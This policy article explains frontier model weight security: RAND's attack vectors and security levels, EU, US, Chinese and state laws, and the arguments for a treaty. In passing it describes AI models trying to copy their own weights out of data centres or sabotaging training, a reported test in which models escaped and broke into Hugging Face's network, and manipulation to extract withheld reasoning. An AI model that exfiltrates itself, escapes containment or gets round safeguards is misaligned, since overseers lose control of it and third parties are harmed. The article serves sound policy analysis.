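# Binding International Security Standards for Protecting Frontier Model Weights

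## Model weights, the threats to them, and what makes a standard binding

Developers store a large AI model as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, change it or pass it on, even without the developer's consent. Binding international security standards would oblige states, and through them the companies under their jurisdiction, to guard these files against theft and sabotage, much as existing agreements oblige states to guard nuclear material. No treaty imposes that duty for weights today. Some people want one, others would start with national law and agreements among allies, and critics think a treaty on weights is the wrong aim. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

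### What the file holds and what a copy is worth

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers. In simplified form, each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds offsets b (usually counted as weights too) and applies a fixed function f to produce the output y = f(Wx + b). Training repeatedly adjusts W and b until the model's answers are good. The result is billions of numbers that, in the words of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), "represent a model's knowledge".

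Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part, and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND on which much later work builds, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

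Ordinarily a developer keeps the file on servers it controls and sells access over the internet, so it can watch how customers use the model, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this when a thief runs a copy on other hardware. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the stolen file, but a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the likely next step, in which the thief redistributes the unrestricted version at scale. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. It also cannot get the file back, and one leaked copy can become thousands. A thief could distribute the file over BitTorrent, the file-sharing protocol that the French company Mistral AI used when it published its own Mixtral 8x7b model.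 The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that BitTorrent's design prevents any one party from controlling it.

A thief who has the weights still needs computing power, the model's architecture and know-how. Running the model for one user takes little computing power, but serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies as agents, takes data centres. The architecture is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the file, and an engineer could memorise it. Know-how is the larger gap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that stolen weights give an immediate, usable capability, while stolen research methods give the capacity to build the next model and later ones. The weights reveal only some of those methods. The same study reports that the computing power needed to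 reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model therefore loses its lead quickly unless the thief can also steal the next version.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the file for anyone to download. RAND excludes such models from its study because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. A security duty therefore covers only closed weights, unless it also restricts publication, which is a separate and more contested step. How much a thief would gain from stealing closed weights depends partly on how far closed models outperform open ones. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall, though it reports better results than some of them on certain tasks.

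### Theft and sabotage

Weight theft means copying closed weights out of their holder's custody without permission. The thief may be an outsider, an employee or an AI system. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on defences against state attackers, argues that companies should treat advanced models as a new kind of insider threat, because a model might try to copy itself out of the data centre.

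Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can capture some of the value of a model's weights by copying some of its capabilities without copying the weights themselves. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 2026) describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract reasoning that the company normally withholds from users. The operators broke no encryption and compromised no database, so stronger security for the weights would not have stopped them.

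Weight sabotage means destroying, disabling or secretly altering weights or the training run that produces them. Thiergart argues that American weights still need guarding if Chinese developers have nearly caught up, because evenly matched rivals have more reason to damage each other's models. She suggests that if AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could reinforce itself and accelerate so sharply that a setback of weeks or months decides who leads. Her more modest argument, that hidden tampering which makes a model slightly worse wastes a developer's time and computing power, holds even without that acceleration.

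Theft and sabotage call for partly different, and sometimes opposed, defences. Guarding against theft means keeping few copies, giving few people access and letting very little data out, while guarding against sabotage requires spare copies, a way to restore them and regular checks that nobody has changed the weights. Every backup is another file to steal, and RAND lists less secure duplicates as one of its attack routes. At the top of its scale, RAND recommends encryption keys with no recovery mechanism and puts security well ahead of availability, which is sensible against a spy but risky against someone who only wants to destroy the model. The study covers only theft, so a treaty that simply adopted its levels would leave most of the sabotage problem unaddressed.

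### Attack routes, attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen of the vectors are ordinary computer intrusion, which spans four categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it altogether. Five more are specific to AI, such as a prompt that triggers malicious code. These five include distillation, so the list is somewhat wider than theft in the strict sense. Rules written only for computer networks would miss many of the remaining 18 vectors: three ways of reaching closed-off data or networks, including wiretaps and reading stray signals from equipment; seven kinds of physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover; three attacks through suppliers;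 and five uses of human agents, including bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job candidates.

The study sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The table compares the classes by their estimated chance of finding a zero-day and using it to advance an attack. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the vendor and the wider security community, so no patch exists.

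| Attacker | People, time and maximum budget | Chance of success with one zero-day | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | up to 20% | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but inside access | 60–80% | SL3 |
| Leading state service, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | over 80% | SL4 |
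| Top state service, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | over 80% | SL5 |

Both kinds of state operation get the top score for this attack, so the scale can't distinguish them. They differ on a related vector, ready access to a whole stock of zero-days, where RAND gives the standard state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success and the top-priority one more than 80 per cent. Amateurs and lone professionals get no more than 20 per cent. By the published scores, nine of the 38 vectors are unlikely to work for anyone except a state, though the study's text gives the number as eight.

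These percentages assume a target with SL1 security, roughly that of an average technology company, and count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker a useful step nearer the weights. A theft may need several such steps. If it needs four, each with an independent 80 per cent chance, the whole operation has about a 41 per cent chance of success. But attackers can try repeatedly. Five independent attempts at 30 per cent give an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 standard operations a year.

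The scores also date from 2024, and AI has since made small attackers more capable, so the estimate of at most 20 per cent for an amateur with $1,000 is probably too low now. Thiergart noted that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reported that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

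Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is the security a company gets by using modern commercial products properly. SL2 adds industry best practice applied without gaps, with encrypted weights kept on servers and every copy tracked. SL3 adds protection against insiders by letting only a few people access the weights, through software that makes copying hard. At SL4 the defender stops trusting software at critical points and relies on hardware, including confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit line but 23 days at one megabyte per second, or less if the thief compressed the file first. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits work and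 how much they burden legitimate users. SL5 requires a completely isolated network, except where the model is serving users, along with protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. A year later Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers had roughly completed SL2 and were working towards SL3. Later company ratings have to be compared with this informal estimate.

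### The public record of thefts

There is little public evidence of weight theft. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had been giving copies to approved researchers when one appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither account involves a break-in at the developer, and whether the leaks count as thefts depends on how one treats people who were allowed to hold a copy but not share it.

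Since then, no confirmed theft of closed weights from a developer's own systems appears to have become public, as of December 2026. Hindustan Times reports that the intruders at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and company credentials, and mentions no closed weights. OpenAI's distillation case involved model outputs. People have taken other secrets from AI companies. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

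No state has been proven to have stolen model weights, but this is weak evidence that none has, because the best operations are the least likely to become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone arguing for a binding standard still has to do so without a proven state theft to cite.

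### Degrees of legal force

RAND presents its levels as guidelines and warns against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. Such guidance can be made binding to very different degrees.

A voluntary pledge is the weakest form of standard. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, for example, leading companies promised to invest in protecting their unreleased weights. A company that breaks such a promise usually suffers only damage to its reputation. An international recommendation carries the authority of the body that issues it, but states may ignore it. The best-known example in security is INFCIRC/225, the International Atomic Energy Agency's advice on protecting nuclear material and facilities. Such advice can become binding when a government copies it into law or a supplier makes it a condition of sale.

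National law is the most direct way to bind a company. A government can enforce it with licences, inspectors and fines, but it mostly applies only within that country, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it. A treaty normally places duties on the governments that join it, so each government has to pass or apply national law before the treaty affects developers. Most treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice.

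The UN Security Council can go further and bind every UN member, including those that object. Resolution 1540 of 2004 did this when it required all states to secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China and the United States have the leading AI developers, and either could veto a rule about weights that it opposed.

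Whether a standard is legally binding does not determine how strict it is. Resolution 1540 binds all states but requires only "appropriate effective" measures, while INFCIRC/225 is not binding by itself but gives detailed recommendations on guards, barriers and alarms. A treaty on weights could likewise require very little, and a technical recommendation could still change what companies do.

### Five questions for any regime

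Regimes can be compared on five points: whom they bind, which attackers they must stop, whether they cover theft, sabotage or both, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. The RAND benchmarks bind nobody. They cover attackers ranging from amateurs to the strongest states, address theft, and provide for no inspector or penalty.

A treaty would need to specify more fully whom it binds, which attackers it covers and who checks compliance. A duty that names only the developer may miss the cloud company that hosts the weights, or a government laboratory that trains its own models. Naming the attackers is awkward when the most capable ones are the intelligence services of the states negotiating the treaty, and a promise to protect one's own weights is different from a promise not to steal others'. The company, a national regulator, other governments or an international inspectorate could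 check compliance, but each would learn details of the defences that would help an attacker.

A treaty could require a state to take specified measures (an obligation of conduct) or to ensure that no theft occurs (an obligation of result). Even an SL5 system, by RAND's definition, is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, so no government could honestly guarantee that no theft will occur. A workable duty would therefore have to concern conduct. A state would breach it only if it failed to take the required measures, whether or not any weights were stolen.

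## Security duties already in force and where they stop

The clearest legal duty to protect a frontier model comes from a single clause in the European Union's AI Act. California and New York require large developers to publish how they secure their weights. US federal agencies have controlled where models may go and who may use them, but have mostly left security to the companies. China relies on its general law on network and data security. The international texts that mention weights are voluntary, and the binding treaties deal with other matters.

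| Instrument | Whom it binds | Attackers it covers | Theft or sabotage | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d), with its voluntary Code | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Act: unspecified; Code: skilled criminal groups, insiders, others the provider expects | Mainly theft, some sabotage | EU AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; recall |
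| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Insiders and outsiders, strength unspecified | Theft and tampering | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | As in California | Theft and tampering | Financial regulator, attorney general | Civil penalties |
| US control on closed weights, January 2025 (not enforced) | Exporters of weights | Unspecified | Unapproved transfer | Commerce Department | Export penalties |
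| US letters on model releases, 2026 | Anthropic | Foreign users | Neither | Commerce Department | Export penalties |
| Chinese network and data laws | Network operators, data handlers | Unspecified | Both, in general terms | Cyberspace regulator, police | Fines, suspension |
| TC260 framework (China) | Nobody | Unspecified | Both | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, G7 code | Nobody | Insiders and outsiders | Mainly theft | Nobody | Loss of reputation |
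| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify | None | Neither specifically | Conference of the parties | No set penalty |
| Budapest and UN cybercrime conventions | States that ratify | Criminal intruders | Both | National police and courts | Prosecution of the intruder |

### The European Union

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The article does not mention weights, but *Recital 115* in the Act's preamble lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers to consider, and securing the weights as one way to protect against them. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty of its own, so the article's binding requirement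 remains an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, largely determines what that word means in practice. Providers who follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defences are meant to withstand. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The chapter describes the non-state outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. These figures almost exactly match RAND's for the crime syndicates at SL3. The definition of insiders includes AI models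 that try to copy themselves out.

The goal therefore covers state intelligence services only if the provider expects them to be a threat. The provider's discretion is limited, because it must consider its models' current and likely future capabilities and explain to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study. A developer that has warned publicly about foreign spies would find it hard to leave them out. But the Code sets no level of protection against them, so an official who thought a company's defences too weak would again have to rely on the word "adequate".

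The controls are more specific than the goal. Signatories keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. At least every six months, they review who may access the weights. They also limit how fast data can leave through the software that handles the weights, and run background checks on staff with access. The list includes confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, but only "as appropriate". A company may replace any listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The list covers sabotage in less detail. Signatories check training data for signs of tampering and guard against sabotage by the models themselves, but the list does not require a spare copy of the weights.

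The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one. Closed models therefore lose the Code's protection as open models improve. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, US government evaluators put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. Two months later they judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. On those estimates, a closed model that led the field at its release would no longer be covered six to eight months later. The exemption does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths, so a developer could claim it for a model that trails overall but is unusually good at finding software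 flaws. Article 55 has no such exemption, and the AI Office could rely on that article instead.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the enforcement date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

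It is uncertain how strictly the Office will enforce these duties. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. The powers it lists do not include a right to enter a data centre and test its security. The Office can learn of lax security from company documents and from staff, for whom it has opened a confidential reporting channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Code calls for regular outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate.

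The EU AI Act applies to providers who sell general-purpose models or otherwise make them available in the EU. For a model intended for that market, its security duty covers the whole life cycle, including development. It is doubtful that the Act covers a model that an American or Chinese developer keeps entirely for internal use, although such a model may be the one most worth stealing.

### California and New York

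California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This covers tampering as well as theft, and it appears to include models already on sale if the developer has not published their weights.

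The legislature set no minimum level of security in SB 53, so each developer in effect writes its own standard. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of that standard, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. These scores cover risk management as a whole, not just security, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More relevant to SB 53, they found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A prosecutor would struggle to show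 that a company had broken such a promise. The law also gives cautious companies a reason to be vague, because a precise commitment, such as one to use a particular kind of encryption, is easier to breach.

SB 53's reporting duty also has a gap. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts unauthorised access to, changes to or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as "critical safety incidents" only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly used it without causing death or injury, the developer would have nothing to report under that heading. The EU Code treats the exfiltration itself as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it.

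The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was more demanding than California's law. It required reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just a description of them, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted stricter federal rules. The governor then negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the amended law repeats California's wording on unreleased weights almost exactly. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*,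 while California generally allows 15 days.

New York could still end up with stronger rules than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department might use that power to specify what a framework must contain on weights. Whether it could also order particular defences is an open legal question, because the statute is now mostly about disclosure. California has no comparable way to update its requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 only requires an agency to report each year on what is out of date, which leaves any change to the legislature.

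### US federal export controls

No federal statute specifically requires a developer to guard its weights. Several bills on frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026, but none had become law. The main powers they would create, to evaluate models and to block dangerous ones, concern the release of models more than the security of their weights. The executive branch has relied on export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners.

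In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Rule, the first export control on model weights. It covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending their weights abroad required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close partner countries, and the rule attached security conditions to storage abroad. No other federal measure has come closer to a security standard for weights, because permission to export them depended partly on how the recipient would protect them. But the rule imposed no duties on a developer that kept its weights on servers in the United States, even if its security was poor, because it was not exporting them.

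The conditions were never enforced. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

The same department used its export powers very differently in 2026. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials had heard from an Amazon researcher about a way round Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic could not check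 every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A second letter on 26 June let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again, and access to Fable returned on 1 July.

Nobody had stolen or moved any weights. Reddie observes that American developers' weights generally stay in the United States while customers elsewhere use the models over the internet, and that export law does not fit this arrangement well. The letter treated foreign customers' use as an export. Mondaq cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer of Anthropic has sued to have the order struck down. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly grant the power to control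 remote access, which suggests that the department may not have it now.

The episode is more useful to weight security as a precedent than as protection. It showed that the government could impose terms on a named developer within days, and a future licence might well include conditions on how the developer guards its weights. But the department did not publish the June letter as a rule, so the letter gave other companies no standard to follow, and a court may yet find that the letter exceeded the department's powers.

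Later federal measures also do not directly address the theft of model weights. In August, Semafor reported that the government was asking leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release so that it could judge the cybersecurity risks the models themselves pose, under a framework the White House did not plan to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November on remote use of advanced chips and servers. The rule may make it harder for a thief in a restricted country to find the computing power to run a stolen model, but it does nothing to prevent the theft.

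### China and other countries

Chinese law covers model weights indirectly. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their networks under a graded scheme, with stricter requirements for systems whose compromise would do more damage. The Data Security Law requires organisations to protect the data they handle, with additional duties for data the state classes as important. Weights stored on a company's server should fall under both laws, but neither sets specific requirements for frontier models. The 2023 rules on generative AI services mostly concern training data and the content that reaches the public.

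The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, comes closer to covering the security of model weights. The first version, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, lists theft and alteration of a model's parameters, including the insertion of backdoors, among the risks developers should address. The framework is guidance and carries no penalty. China would also gain less from a rule protecting closed weights as long as its leading developers publish theirs. The National Law Review describes free downloads as the main structural difference between the leading Chinese models and their American rivals.

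Countries without a frontier developer still matter, because data centres on their territory may hold copies of the weights. Most have not legislated for developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Those provisions cover risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, so the figure does not directly measure weight security, but it suggests that these governments have rarely placed binding duties on the companies that build models. Britain's government has tried to make the country a centre for AI security, but it also relies on a voluntary code. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the code's advice on confidential weights as "proportionate protection".

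### International pledges and treaties

The Seoul pledge on unreleased weights covers both cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The first sixteen signatories included China's Zhipu AI, so the pledge crossed the main geopolitical divide. It sets no level of protection, so a company can comply by spending almost any amount on security. The frameworks to which Stelling and colleagues gave such low scores grew out of the same summit.

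The G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is slightly more detailed. It recommends physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and suggests storing weights in a secure environment with limited access. It is also voluntary, but the passage in Recital 115 about securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" follows it almost word for word. The code thus helped shape the explanation of a legal duty that now carries fines, though a voluntary text can have this influence only if a legislature chooses to use it.

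The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 12 requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable AI systems. These could include requirements on adequate security, but a government could comply without mentioning model weights. The convention also excludes national defence, does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, and generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use. These exclusions cover much of what a weight-security treaty would be meant to protect, including an unreleased model in a company's laboratory. China did not take part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues count eleven states from outside the Council that did, none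 of them in continental East Asia.

The cybercrime conventions instead aim to punish intruders. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise entering a computer system without right, intercepting private transmissions, and damaging, deleting or altering data. Stealing weights by hacking would normally involve illegal access, and secretly changing them would normally involve altering data. The United States is a party to the convention, but China and Russia are not. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains similar offences and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. China and Russia signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

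Neither convention requires the victim of a theft to have had adequate security. The Budapest Convention makes companies liable when poor supervision lets someone commit a crime for the company's benefit, which does not cover a developer whose weights a spy has copied. Under the UN convention's chapter on prevention, states need only endeavour to act, and encouraging service providers to strengthen their security is listed as one possible step. Criminal law is also a poor deterrent against attackers at SL4 and SL5, because a government that sends its officers to steal a model is unlikely to arrest them or hand them over.

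None of these treaties requires a holder of weights to protect them. The closest provision is in an older agreement, Article 39 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which binds both China and the United States. Members must give legal protection to secret commercial information, but only if the person in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that left its weights unguarded might lose the right to sue whoever took them, but it would not have broken any international rule.

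## The case for a treaty duty to protect weights

Supporters of a treaty want governments to owe one another a duty to protect the weights on their territory. They argue that a theft in one country endangers people in others, that careful developers need protection from careless competitors, and that nobody can enforce limits on AI if copies of the models could be anywhere. Much of this reasoning comes from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI because it fears human extinction. Each treats weight security as one part of a larger plan.

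### Harm that crosses borders

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses some of its lead over competitors. It does not bear most of the harm if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital in another country, so it has too little reason to prevent the theft. Its government can make it take account of harm at home but has less reason to care about harm abroad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that other governments will not want frontier models trained in states without safeguards, because insecure systems there could harm their own countries.

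Security could benefit the world far more than it benefits the developer or country paying for it. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $400 million, other people in its country $500 million, and people abroad $5 billion. The measure saves the developer an expected $20 million a year, less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. It saves the whole country $45 million, so a government that counts only its own residents doesn't require it either. But it saves the world $295 million. Under a treaty, each government would pay for some protection that mainly benefits foreigners, and its own residents would benefit from protection that other governments pay for.

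A thief can also choose the easiest target. Suppose four countries each have a developer with a similar model, and the yearly chance of theft is 5 per cent at three of the developers and 40 per cent at the fourth. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one model in a year is about 49 per cent. Cutting the risk at the three safer developers to 1 per cent each would lower that chance only to 42 per cent, while cutting the risk at the fourth to 5 per cent would lower it to 19 per cent. The safer developers' countries therefore have good reason to want a rule that binds the fourth country.

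This argument is strongest for theft by criminals or terrorists, who might use a model against anyone. It is weaker for theft by a rival state, because much of the loss falls on the victim's own country, which already has a strong reason to prevent it. It is also weaker for sabotage, which mostly harms the model's owner unless someone secretly alters a model that people abroad rely on. No theft of closed weights from a developer's own systems has been confirmed, so any estimate of the harm abroad is a guess. If that harm is small, national law would be enough.

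### Careful developers and careless competitors

Strict security costs money and slows research, since data moves more slowly and fewer people can work with the weights. A developer that accepts those delays may fall behind one that doesn't. Two competitors might both prefer that both be careful, yet each gains by cutting corners whatever the other does. A common minimum security standard removes that temptation if someone enforces it.

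Belfield applies this reasoning to states. Governments with strict rules will want assurance that others are not undercutting them. He warns that a country could set itself up as a "compute haven", using lax rules to attract developers much as a tax haven attracts money. He adds that companies would benefit from having to satisfy one set of rules instead of a dozen. Reporting deadlines in New York and California already differ.

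Unlike most regulatory burdens, however, security partly benefits the company that pays for it, because protecting its weights also protects its lead. Competition therefore mainly discourages measures that slow a developer down more than they help it by preventing theft. These probably include many of the most demanding measures.

A treaty would also add less here than it first appears to. Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, so a federal law could put them on an equal footing without any foreign government's consent. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies that publish their best models, so a duty to protect closed weights would fall almost entirely on American companies. This argument for a treaty would be much stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

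### Keeping weights where inspectors can find them

Governments may one day agree to limit how companies and armies use AI, such as by requiring every copy of a powerful model to run with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, explains why such a limit would depend on weight security. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy, because a single unmonitored one could break the rule. Running a frontier model takes far fewer specialised chips than training it, so a secret copy would be much easier to hide than a secret training run. If the weights never left the data centre where the developer trained the model, or a handful of others, inspectors would know where to look for running copies.

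Scher and Thiergart rated this approach as moderately feasible and estimated in November 2024 that it would take one to five years to develop. They considered several alternatives. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. A developer could also run one layer of the model in a monitored data centre so that the rest would be useless without it, but they call this idea speculative. Governments could also put controls on nearly all the world's AI chips, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be much harder than confining the weights.

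The security would have to work against the developer and the state that hosts it as well as outside thieves, because a government that wanted to cheat could order the developer to copy its model to a secret site. Ordinary security standards, including RAND's, treat the developer as the defender. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might have to collaborate on the security. This would create a new insider risk, because foreign experts would learn how the defences work.

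One proposal is to start work on security well before any agreement on limits, because nobody can recall a leaked model. The heading of the relevant passage warns that this "may be the only chance" to monitor how models run. Its proponents concede that strong American export controls on chips, combined with very strong security for American weights, might make international cooperation unnecessary for a while, since the United States could then control frontier development through its own laws. Good weight security would make an AI treaty easier to enforce, though it would also make one less urgent in that scenario.

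### What the proposals say about weights

Belfield proposes four institutions that all involve weight security: national regulation of frontier AI, an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor that regulation, a Secure Chips Agreement to reward compliance, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models.

Under the proposal, national regulation would first require companies to tell their government how they protect their weights. This step built on a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The requirements would then become stricter and more specific, perhaps along the lines of RAND's security levels. Companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 might need help from their country's intelligence agencies. Governments would agree at the international AI summits on which level each kind of model needs. An agency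 would check compliance at first by comparing companies' published policies with independent auditors' findings, and later perhaps by visiting data centres.

As a penalty, the chips agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced AI chips, which must also have hardware features that make models harder to steal. Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date quickly, so no one can stockpile them for long, and because a few places control the supply: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would work less well against China, which is developing its own supply. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

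He ranks a purely national project as the most secure, an allied one second and private companies last. By this ranking, international cooperation makes a national project less secure, so governments that want to protect weights together should probably agree on a standard and apply it separately, without giving one another access to the models.

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more restrictive. It would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would also require clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in declared and monitored facilities. A council initially consisting of the United States and China would govern the agreement.

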